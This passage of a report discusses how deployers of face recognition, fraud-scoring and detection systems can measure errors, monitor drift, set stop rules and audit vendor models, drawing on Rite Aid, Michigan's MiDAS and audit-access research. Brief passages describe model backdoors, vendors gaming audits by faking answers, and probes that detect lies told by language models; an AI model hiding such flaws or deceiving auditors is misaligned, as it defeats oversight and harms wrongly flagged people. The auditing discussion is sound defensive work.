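The exceptions are substantial. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if a senior official certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal held that trials were subject to the same duty as any other use. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The intelligence agencies are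 exempt altogether.

An agency could also use the phrase "principal basis" to avoid these obligations. It could call its face matches leads, as British police do, and conclude that they are not the principal basis for any arrest. It would have to write down that conclusion and publish a summary, so outsiders could at least compare it with what investigators do.

These rules are a White House instruction rather than a statute, so a later memorandum could withdraw them. None had done so by mid-2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) still refers agencies to them, and OMB's list of memoranda (2026) showed no replacement in July.

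### Whether disclosure can replace testing

Colorado's change in approach raises the question of whether deployers need to test at all. The argument against testing is that people will contest false alerts if the deployer tells everyone it flags. The deployer could then correct each mistake and learn how often its system is wrong, without hiring volunteers or statisticians.

Tests are bad at measuring rare errors. A shop that sends 100 volunteers past its camera learns almost nothing about its false alert rate, but real customers provide a far larger sample. A shop with 10,000 visitors a week and one false alert per 5,700 visitors would have about 91 false alerts a year. If it heard about all of them, it would know its rate to within about 20%. Complaints can also reveal wrong listings and staff mistakes, which a test of the model would miss.

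Cost also limits which duties a deployer can meet. The owner of three shops can give customers a printed notice but cannot pay for a test with 130,000 passes from each ethnic group. If the law requires the test, the owner may give up a useful system or buy a consultant's report that goes unused. The 2024 Colorado act partly addressed this problem by exempting many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its risk-management programme and impact assessments.

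The argument depends on people learning about alerts. Staff may silently follow a flagged customer around the shop, and she cannot learn from a sign at the door that the system flagged her. Colorado requires detailed notice only after an adverse decision in one of the listed fields. The Rite Aid order went further and required individual notice of harmful action based on an alert.

People who learn of an alert must be able to prove it wrong, and how hard that is depends on the system. A customer can often disprove a face match with a driving licence, provided the shop knows the name of the person on its list. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport just to learn that he was not on its database. Someone wrongly listed for theft has to prove that he did not steal, and the footage that could clear him usually belongs to the shop. A student accused of using a chatbot may have drafts to show,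 but one who wrote the essay in one sitting has none. Disclosure would work better if the deployer had to support any accusation that was disputed.

Finally, someone needs to count how many challenges succeed. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but not to make this count or send it to the vendor. The attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions, but not on false alerts. Without a count, a shop could wrongly flag the same kind of customer every month, apologise each time, and never change its alert threshold.

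A count of complaints can also mislead. If one in ten of the 91 wrongly flagged customers complains, the shop will count nine errors and conclude that its false alert rate is about 1 in 57,000, a tenth of the true rate. If one group suffers twice as many false alerts as another but is half as likely to complain, the two groups will appear to fare equally well. People who struggle with English or are afraid of the police may be the least likely to complain. Complaints also won't reveal the listed thieves the camera misses, since those thieves have no reason to report it.

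Disclosure also comes too late for the first people harmed, because a letter 30 days after the decision cannot undo an arrest or a search in front of other shoppers. Before a system goes live, no one has complained about it yet, so only a test can show whether it is fit to use.

For a small shop, it is probably best for the vendor to pay for the large tests of the model and spread the cost across its clients. The shop can cheaply check its own cameras and staff, tell each person it confronts why, and send the outcome of every dispute to the vendor, which can look for patterns across clients.

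## Monitoring a system after it is in use

A deployer can find errors in its system by checking its own records, without waiting for complaints. These records usually show when and where each alert occurred, which watchlist entry triggered it, how high it scored and what staff did next. Checking them requires no access to the vendor's model, and sometimes the times and places alone show that alerts were wrong.

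### Alerts that cannot all be right

The FTC alleged that during one five-day period, Rite Aid's system sent more than 900 alerts for a single picture, in more than 130 stores. Hundreds came from New York, hundreds from Los Angeles, and others from cities as far apart as Seattle and Norfolk, Virginia. One person could not have visited so many stores across the country in five days, so nearly all of these alerts must have been false. Employees still told customers to leave because of them.

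In May 2020 a Rite Aid store in the Bronx added another photo to the list. By July the photo had set off more than 1,000 alerts, at least 13 a day, and over 99% of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles. The photo accounted for nearly 5% of the chain's alerts in that period, which puts the total at a little over 20,000. The list held at least tens of thousands of people, so an average entry set off at most about one alert. If Rite Aid had ranked its entries by number of alerts, this photo would have stood out within days.

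A chain can also look for alerts for the same watchlist entry at stores too far apart for one person to have plausibly visited both in the time between alerts. Rite Aid's system produced more than 2,000 such alerts. A single pair within 24 hours is weak evidence of an error, because a shoplifter can fly from New York to California. But one picture from a Los Angeles store set off more than 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia over a few months, each within a day of an alert in California. If one person could not have caused both alerts in a pair, at least one is false, so counting such pairs that have no alert in common gives a minimum number of false alerts. The count misses false alerts about innocent customers who live near the listed person and resemble them.

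More than 5,000 of Rite Aid's alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that listed the person. Distance alone is weaker evidence of a false match, because some thieves travel. Still, employees complained about these alerts, and Rite Aid could have stopped them by limiting each entry to nearby stores.

Rite Aid disputed the FTC's allegations, but these particular ones concern times and store locations, which are much harder to misremember than a conversation at the door.

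### Why a log makes a system look better than it is

Most false alerts are not obvious, so counting them requires finding out who each flagged person was. Verification bias is the error that arises when checked cases differ from unchecked ones. In medicine, it occurs in studies that give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. These studies show how many positive results were wrong, but not how many sick patients the first test missed.

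A watchlist system has the same problem. In the earlier example, a million people passed the camera and the system raised 178 correct alerts and 175 false ones. The system detected 89% of the listed people if 200 were in that crowd, but fewer than half if 400 were. The log would be identical in both cases, so even if every alert were checked correctly, the deployer could use it to calculate the share of alerts that are correct but not the detection rate.

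Real checking is far from perfect. Suppose a shop receives 600 alerts, half of them wrong, and staff record an outcome for only a third of the alerts, as Rite Aid's staff did. As in the earlier example, they approve 95% of the correct alerts they check and half of the wrong ones.

| What staff recorded | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| "Match" | 95 | 50 | 145 |
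| "Bad match" | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| All alerts | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Half of the alerts were correct, but a manager who counts every alert as correct unless staff marked it bad will report 91%, and a more careful manager who leaves out the unchecked alerts will report 73%.

The Bronx photo shows how misleading the first method can be. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of its alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". Counting the other alerts as correct would make the photo look at least 97% accurate. But the recorded outcomes do not prove that every alert was false, since employees may have recorded an outcome only when the mistake was obvious.

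### How to correct the log

The most useful way to monitor a system in use is to check a random sample of its alerts against evidence that the system did not use, such as an identity document, a student's drafts or a call to a bank customer. A computer should select the sample, because staff who choose the alerts themselves may avoid the awkward ones. With 100 alerts, the deployer could estimate the share that are correct to within about ten percentage points.

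Some alerts will remain unresolved, and the deployer should report them as such. If 60 of 100 alerts prove correct, 20 prove wrong and nobody can settle the other 20, the share of correct alerts is between 60% and 80%. Dropping the unresolved alerts would give a falsely precise 75%.

Random checks of people who set off no alert could, in principle, reveal missed offenders, but they are unworkable for a shop camera. In the crowd described earlier, the system missed 22 listed people among almost a million unflagged passers-by, so staff would have to identify about 45,000 people to find one. Random checks work better for a benefit agency, because fraud is more common among claims than wanted people are in a street. If 2% of unflagged claims were fraudulent, fully investigating 500 of them would find about ten cases of fraud.

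Shops can measure how often the system misses listed people by adding volunteers to the list and sending them in, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors. A shop can repeat the test every month with a small group, without telling staff when. Suppose the system normally detects 89% of listed people, and the shop investigates whenever it misses four or more of ten volunteers. The shop would investigate needlessly in fewer than 2% of months. If detection fell to the 50.7% measured in Chelmsford, the shop would have about an 82% chance of noticing in the first month and about a 97% chance of noticing within two months.

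Comparing sites can reveal problems that an average hides. If the average store has four alerts marked wrong in a month, a store with 12 is worth visiting, because chance alone would produce a count that high in only about one in 1,000 store-months. The cause may be a badly placed camera, an employee who adds blurred photos to the list, or a few customers who look like people on the list.

Stored scores can point to differences between groups even if the shop never records anyone's ethnicity. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in stores where the largest local group was Black or Asian than in stores where it was white. Low scores were also more common in alerts for entries with typically feminine names than in those for masculine names. Poor cameras in some neighbourhoods might explain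 part of the gap, but customers there would face more false accusations whatever the cause. The store employees who decided whether to confront customers generally did not see the scores.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Routine sampling would have exposed the errors in MiDAS, Michigan's system for processing unemployment benefits, within weeks. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired three private companies to develop it and related software, and the contract to build it cost more than $47 million, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Fast Enterprises' *Michigan’s Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing* describes MiDAS as an implementation of the company's FastUI software. Claimants later sued Fast Enterprises and the other two contractors, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions, according to the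 Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

The agency could see how MiDAS reached its findings. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it had programmed the software with logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. One rule recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire. MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an online account, which people had little reason to open once their benefits had ended.

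Another rule spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided that sum by the quarter's 13 weeks and accused him of earning $723.62 a week while claiming to be unemployed. A lawyer for the claimants told Undark that when an employer and a claimant disagreed about why a job had ended, the system treated the employer's account as correct.

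People accused of fraud had to repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty. If they did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Even a prompt appeal did not always prevent this. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and seized his tax refund although he had protested in time. It declared the demand void three months later.

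Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its old ones. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts from the first review, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the counts from the last.

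| Review | Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency had alleged fraud against 49,910 people, each of whom could have several findings. In its final review, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those it examined. The 93% figure describes only the first batch, but later accounts often treat it as the error rate of the whole system. For example, Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings. If the first batch was part of the final review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings, so the first batch was worse than the rest and a random sample would have given a better estimate.

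According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed fraud findings the person had received benefits without being entitled to them but had not intended fraud. The system may often have correctly flagged improper payments, but the fraud findings were still wrong. A monitoring check has to test the accusation that the deployer actually makes, which here was fraud.

The computer alone made about 1,800 findings a month, and 85% of them were wrong. A random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 errors, and the chance of it containing ten or fewer errors would have been about 1 in 4,000. If the agency had checked 20 findings at the end of the first month and then stopped the automated findings, it would have avoided most of the false accusations that followed.

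The check would have worked only with evidence from outside MiDAS. Investigators had looked at the 22,589 findings in the last row, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. In an earlier batch that investigators handled, 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who accepted the average would confirm the mistake. The remedy was to ask the employer for weekly figures, but the agency found employers were often slow to provide them.

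The agency also had warnings that required no sampling. On 29 April 2014 a judge blamed a false fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The automatic findings continued for more than 15 months after that ruling. If the 40,195 automatic findings were spread evenly over time, nearly 28,000 came after it. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reported that a state audit found judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, and that the backlog of all appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015.

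The complaints that reached staff were a poor guide to the scale of the problem because they left out most of the unhappy claimants. The agency's phone line received more than 260,000 calls during business hours in one month of 2014, and about 90% went unanswered. Many of the accused had moved and never received the letter.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Checking 20 findings a month would have cost a tiny fraction of that, even though the agency had laid off hundreds of the employees who investigated fraud.

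### When the system changes

A good test result can become outdated because of drift, a change in a system's performance that occurs when its surroundings change but its software does not. For example, afternoons get darker in winter, a new display blocks part of a camera's view, or students switch to a chatbot with a different style. An employee told Rite Aid's vendor that most of the images from the chain's face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because the cameras did not adjust to changing daylight. Rite Aid also generally kept watchlist images indefinitely. When a watchlist grows, a test on last year's shorter list understates this year's false alerts.

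A vendor update can suddenly change how a system performs, and tests done before the update describe only the old version. A new model may score the same two faces differently, so that a threshold of 55 produces more false matches than before. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the deployer may not know about the update, because the screen and the threshold can stay the same.

To detect when the vendor has changed the system, the deployer can run a fixed test set through it every week, such as 500 essays that students wrote under supervision. If the system always gives the same input the same score, as most software does, even one changed score shows that the vendor has altered something. If scores vary slightly between runs, the deployer can run the set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

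The next step is to find out whether the new version is worse. Suppose the old version wrongly flagged four of the 500 essays, and the new one flags those four and 12 more. Only the 12 essays on which the versions disagree matter for the comparison. If the new version were no worse, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all 12 would be new false flags is 1 in 4,096. The university can therefore be confident, without knowing how the model works, that the update made the detector more prone to false flags.

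Benefit agencies can use old cases in the same way. When MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, some records were lost in the move or were in a form the new system could not read. MiDAS accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud even though he had truthfully reported that he quit his job. If the agency had run a few hundred settled cases through both systems before the switch, the comparison would have shown accusations like this one.

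A fixed test set does not reflect changes in the crowd, so the deployer should also monitor the system's results in everyday use. For example, the share of British police face searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14% after chiefs raised the threshold. A force that didn't know about the change could have noticed it after 20 searches, because the chance that five or fewer of them would return a match is about 0.5% at the old setting and about 95% at the new one.

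The two methods work best together. If scores on the fixed set change, the software has changed. If those scores stay the same but the number of alerts jumps, the cause is more likely to be the watchlist, the cameras or the people passing them. Neither method replaces the random checks. In the earlier example, an update could halve the correct alerts from 178 to 89 and raise the false ones from 175 to 264. The total would still be 353, but the share of false alerts would rise from about half to about three-quarters.

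### Rules for stopping

A stop rule sets out in advance which results will make the deployer stop acting on alerts. Without one, managers decide after seeing bad results, when they have already paid for the system and defended it in public. The FTC order required Rite Aid to shut its system down if errors put customers at risk, but it left the company to decide when that had happened.

A numerical threshold makes the decision whether to stop a system harder to avoid. Suppose a shop will tolerate 20% of its alerts being wrong, checks 20 random alerts each month, and stops using the system if eight or more are wrong. If half of all alerts are wrong, the shop has about an 87% chance of stopping in the first month. If exactly 20% are wrong, the chance of an unnecessary stop is about 3% each month, or roughly one in three over a year. The shop can reduce that risk by checking more alerts. If only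 10% of all alerts are wrong, an unnecessary stop is very unlikely.

A monthly sample will rarely include the worst mistakes, so the deployer also needs a rule for responding to single events. A shop might suspend all calls to the police after one wrongful arrest, even if its overall error rate looks good. The deployer can restrict a system without switching it off entirely. Michigan kept MiDAS after August 2015 but required staff to make the fraud findings. A shop could remove one photo, suspend the system in one store or limit staff to observing.

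One objection is that a deployer is a poor judge of its own alerts. An employee who has just thrown out a customer has a reason to record the match as correct. Michigan's agency also had a financial reason to treat its findings as correct, because its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to Kohl. In the vendor's account, which Kohl quotes, officials said "I guess maybe you should turn it off now" about the automatic findings only when newspapers took up the story.

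The objection is strong, but the first review of MiDAS partly answers it. Undark reports that the review took place after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the agency to audit its findings. The agency then reversed 93% of the batch it examined, so the review was not a whitewash. Its own records were good enough to expose the errors once someone outside the agency pressed it to check.

The deployer can collect the evidence, but someone with no stake in the result should draw the sample and set the limit beforehand. For a state agency, that could be the auditor who already inspects its accounts. The owner of three shops could ask the manager of one to check alerts from another, without telling that manager what the staff there decided.

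## Whether a deployer can vouch for a model it cannot inspect

A shop that checks a random sample of its alerts, sends volunteers past its cameras and watches for updates can learn a good deal about its system without seeing the model. How much it needs to learn depends on what it wants to claim to a customer, a court or a regulator. Evidence that about one in ten alerts is wrong may give no support to the claim that the system treats everyone alike. Assurance means evidence good enough to justify relying on a stated claim, so the deployer has to choose the claim before it can know how much access it needs.

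Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. White-box access gives the tester the whole model, including the weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results. A deployer can have outside-the-box access without any of the others. The Rite Aid order called for the training data but not the weights.

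Many deployers have less than black-box access. A university can paste any essay into a detector, but a shop with a live camera can test its system only by having people walk past the camera, and the shop usually sees no score for anyone the system did not flag.

| Claim | Is black-box access enough? | What else the deployer needs | Would the model's internals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average error rate here is X | Yes | Proof of who the flagged people were, and volunteers to measure missed people | No |
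| The error rate for each group is X | Yes, with enough people | Many people from each group whom the tester knows to be innocent | Very little, though the training data may show which groups to test most |
| There are no rare, severe failures | No | Incident reports from all clients, attempts to fool the system, and limits on what staff may do | They help to find failures but cannot show that none remain |
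| The system flagged this person because of X | Sometimes | The pictures, records or rules behind the alert | A lot for simple rules, less for neural networks |
| An update has not changed the results | Yes, for the cases tested | A fixed test set and notice of updates | Hardly, though a fingerprint of the model file would show that it had changed |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The vendor can publish a fingerprint with each version without revealing the model. The deployer still has to trust that the vendor is running the fingerprinted file.

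### The argument for looking inside

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models mostly had only black-box access. Google had argued in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code. The paper's case against relying on black-box tests has five premises:

1. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter.
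2. Some failures occur only on inputs that testers would not think of.
3. A developer who knows the test can correct the system's answers to it and leave the flaw in place.
4. Outputs alone do not reliably show why a system made a decision or how to repair it.
5. Auditors who can see the weights, training data and documents find failures and causes that queries miss.

It concludes that black-box tests are not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

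The first premise is true, but a deployer can still measure an average, just as a pollster can estimate public opinion without interviewing every voter. Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. A random sample requires only the modest assumption that next month's customers will resemble this month's.

The second premise is much stronger. Changes to an image that a person would barely notice can make a vision model fail, and these changes are easier to calculate with the weights than to find by trial and error. A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only when the input includes a particular mark. A random sample of shoppers would almost never include that mark. A test can also miss an ordinary weakness if no volunteer has a face that the software confuses with others.

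Seeing the weights would improve the odds of finding such failures, but the fifth premise does not imply that an auditor will find them all. The paper calls thorough analysis of large networks an open problem. Nobody, including the vendor, can therefore vouch that a model has no rare, severe failures. A deployer can more credibly vouch for what happens after a failure, for example that no employee will call the police based on an alert alone.

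Much of the paper concerns large language models. It recommends retraining a model slightly to see whether dangerous knowledge resurfaces, which matters for a chatbot trained on much of the internet. A face matcher has no such knowledge, so this recommendation hardly applies to a shop that uses one.

### The argument for testing results

On one view, a deployer can vouch for a suspicion system by testing it, without inspecting the model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, and police forces check breathalysers with gas that contains a known amount of alcohol, which doesn't require officers to understand the sensor. Similarly, the share of a shop's alerts that are wrong depends on the system's outputs and the people in that shop, and the model's weights contain no information about the lighting at the entrance or who will come in.

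Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give this view some support. They argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system, whatever is inside it. They leave open when an auditor needs more.

The argument holds for the average error rate, but the comparisons with medicines and breathalysers make software seem easier to vouch for than it is. A vendor can replace a model overnight without telling anyone, which a drug company cannot do with a medicine's ingredients. A breathalyser measures one quantity and can be checked against a reference gas, but no reference set of faces covers everyone who might enter a shop.

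Small deployers are a harder case. Suppose a shop receives 12 alerts in a year and establishes that exactly one was wrong. Its long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, so the shop cannot vouch for much. To narrow that range, it needs more alerts, not access to the model's weights. If 200 similar shops pooled their results and found the same proportion wrong, they would know their average error rate to within about one percentage point. But a badly placed camera could make one shop's rate worse than the average, so each shop would still have to check its own equipment.

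Testing by results is weakest against a vendor that tunes its system to the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers exposed the cheating with another test of outputs, by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A shop can do the equivalent by sending unannounced volunteers through its normal entrance, so that the vendor cannot tell who is a tester. A university can mix essays of known origin into a normal batch. A public benchmark offers less protection, because the vendor may have trained on its images.

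### An experiment on access and data

Cen returned to the question of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026). The three trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied each probe's size, how much of a model it could access and how many queries it could use.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A gap of 1 would mean that the model always gave the two groups opposite answers. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. Among the larger probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while letting it see inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to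 0.03. The researchers attribute this small improvement to the fact that the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs.

These figures do not apply to a face recognition camera, because each classifier took only five numbers as input and learned from synthetic data. The explanation still applies, and is even more relevant to a camera, because false alerts are so rare that a tester needs far more data than the experiment used. The researchers also measured how often a model gave each answer, while an innocent customer cares about false alerts. To compare how often each group gets false alerts, a tester has to know who is innocent, and inspecting the model's layers cannot show that.

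The second task was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a faked answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they had. Averaged over all other settings, adding the model's raw score raised this to about 0.58, and adding all three hidden layers (the model's intermediate stages) raised it to about 0.69.

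Casper and colleagues' third premise therefore has experimental support, at least for small classifiers. The easiest lesson for deployers to apply is to demand scores as well as alerts. But the experiment is less worrying for a shop than for a laboratory, because a vendor can fake answers only to queries it knows are tests.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Giving probes access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the same kind of score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes trained on only 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. With the most data and full access, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds.

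Face matchers and fraud scores do not answer questions, so the benefit of the first hidden layer does not apply to them. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 is more relevant because it shows that inspecting a model's internals can also produce errors. An auditor who reports no sign of a flaw should be able to show that the method detects such flaws when they are present, including kinds it was not developed on.

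### Why the system flagged this person

A customer who asks why a camera flagged her mostly wants to know whom she was matched to and what that person did. The shop can answer with the two pictures, the score and the watchlist entry. It is much harder to explain why the model gave those two faces a high score, and describing the network's internal numbers would not help her prove that she is someone else.

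A benefit claimant has more need to know what produced the model's score. If the agency can query the model, it can change one fact at a time, such as the claimant's postcode, and see whether the fraud score falls below the limit. If it does, the postcode made a difference in that case. But such facts are correlated, so a claim with a new postcode and the old rent may be unlike anything in the training data. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built this way often fail to identify what caused the output. White-box methods give the auditor more tools, though these are also imperfect.

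Access to a system's internals can be decisive when the system applies simple rules. Anyone who compared the earnings rule in Michigan's MiDAS with Kevin Grifka's pay records could have seen why it accused him and why it was wrong. The agency could read the rule, but nobody used that access to check the accusations, which continued for almost two years.

### Finding a gap without being able to fix it

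A deployer that discovers its system treats groups differently may be unable to repair the model. It can then only adjust the outputs, for example by changing a threshold. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections on early warning systems, which colleges buy to identify students at risk of not finishing their programmes.

The researchers used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not run the corrections on the vendor's own model, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as a model they could not inspect or change. The corrections could use the replica's scores and the students' demographic groups, and one also used other college data. The researchers then counted errors on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

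The replica flagged about 24% of domestic students as at risk and 8% of international students. Two of the six corrections widened this gap. Both were built on the assumption that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one, so they gave international students more favourable predictions. One changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students the system missed from 56% to 77%. A third correction brought the two groups' rates close together by flagging about half of all students, far more than the college's advisers could meet.

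McConvey and colleagues attribute the failures largely to contracts that keep colleges from seeing or changing the model. Those contracts explain why a college would depend on such corrections, but not why two of them helped the wrong group. The outputs showed each group's flag rate. When the researchers used those rates instead of group size to choose which group to help, one of the two corrections cut the gap from 16 percentage points to about 9, but it also missed more struggling domestic students. The other correction then changed nothing. A college with only black-box access could have found both problems by comparing the results before and after the correction.

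The researchers expect the limits on what a user can adjust to hold for other purchased systems, but they don't expect the replica's exact error rates to hold. The difference between a warning system and a suspicion system also matters, because a flag from a student warning system leads to an offer of help, so missing a student is the worse mistake, while a flag in a shop may lead to a search.

One correction reduced the share of students wrongly flagged among those who went on to succeed, from 6.9% to 0.5% for men and from 3.4% to 0.2% for women. But it also increased the share of struggling students the system missed, from 41% to 73% for men and from 56% to 84% for women. That is a disaster in a college, but a shop might accept a similar trade-off, letting more thieves get away so that fewer innocent people are accused. The shop should still be careful about claiming equality. In the college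 system, the gap between men and women who were wrongly flagged fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, yet successful men were still roughly twice as likely as successful women to be flagged.

A shop would also struggle to apply most of these corrections, because they depend on knowing each person's group. A college has this information in its records, but a shop's camera system would have to guess each visitor's ethnicity. A shop that finds a gap can realistically only raise the threshold for everyone, limit what staff do with alerts, or press the vendor to retrain the model.

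### How banks check models they cannot open

American bank supervisors have dealt with this problem the longest. In joint guidance with the Federal Reserve, the OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, told banks to hold a vendor's model to the same principles as their own. A bank was to require evidence of how the vendor had designed and tested the model, and to find out whether the data used to build it resembled the bank's own situation.

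If the vendor withheld the code, the bank might have to rely more on two black-box methods. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and observing how far the output moves, such as raising a test payment from $900 to $1,000 to see whether its fraud score jumps. Benchmarking means comparing the output with that of another model. The guidance warned that close agreement could give false comfort. Models can make the same mistake, as the seven AI-writing detectors did when they wrongly flagged the same essays. The bank also had to compare the model's predictions with its own outcomes, which for a fraud alert would mean finding out whether the customer had made the payment.

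The guidance also treated staff corrections as evidence. If employees often overrule a model and are right to do so, the model probably needs revision. A shop could learn the same from how often staff press the "no match" button, if they check the alerts properly.

Federal supervisors replaced their earlier guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data and to compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. It no longer tells banks to require evidence about the model from the vendor, and it accepts that they may not receive the code, data or methods. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the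 guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the supervisors also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The new guidance covers such models only in general terms.

Two definitions in the new guidance limit its value to people whom a bank wrongly suspects. The first excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which would probably exclude a rule like the one in MiDAS. The second limits model risk to the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank may lose almost nothing by freezing an innocent customer's account, so it could manage its own risk well without ever counting the innocent customers it had blocked.

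The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, but examiners are asking about them anyway. By the summer of 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI vendors during routine examinations (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine*). That autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The framework covers fraud detection and treats vendor risk as a matter of assurance. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, also have new questions and risk tiers for their examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

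Banks thus face softer written standards, but examiners visit them, ask questions and can demand to see the test results. These visits, which supermarkets do not receive, may matter more than the written standards. But the guidance does not require banks to publish their results, so outsiders cannot tell whether 15 years of validation have reduced the number of customers whom banks wrongly suspect.

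Supervisors accept that small banks cannot do all of this. The OCC (2025) told community banks that they need not validate their models every year, and that they would not receive negative feedback solely for how often or how thoroughly they did so, if their choice was reasonable. A small shop has even more reason to do less, and it needs someone else to do part of the work.

### Getting the evidence from someone else

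A contract is the most direct way for a deployer to get information about a model it cannot inspect. McConvey and colleagues point out that audit rights are often useless in practice, because the buyer lacks the expertise or the vendor does not cooperate. A shop without engineers, for example, can do little with a right to read the source code. It should instead ask for notice before each update, permission to test, the score behind every alert and a summary of errors at other clients. The vendor can provide all of these without revealing how the model works. A single shop may not get even these terms, but a trade association that negotiates for several hundred shops might.

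Shared testing by a public laboratory suits the claims about groups. The laboratory can recruit volunteers once and test every vendor's software on them, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it used the same video for NEC and Corsight. But reused recordings are more useful to a vendor that wants to tune its model, so the laboratory has to keep them secret and replace them from time to time. It also has to test the version that shops run.

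A third-party auditor can inspect what the vendor will not show its customers. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this without leaking the model. For example, the auditor can test it remotely without being able to copy it, or work in a secure room at the vendor's offices. Financial auditors already see confidential records under non-disclosure clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Given these precedents, a vendor cannot credibly claim that secrecy rules out all inspection.

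The deployer then has to trust the auditor instead of the vendor. Accreditation, in which a separate body checks that the auditor is competent and independent, is meant to justify that trust. But according to Casper and colleagues, AI auditing had no widely adopted norms for checking auditors in January 2024. A certificate for good management, like the one Essex Police cited for Corsight, does not make up for this lack. A useful audit report would include the version, the threshold, the length of the watchlist, the number of people tested, the number of errors found and what the auditor was allowed to see.

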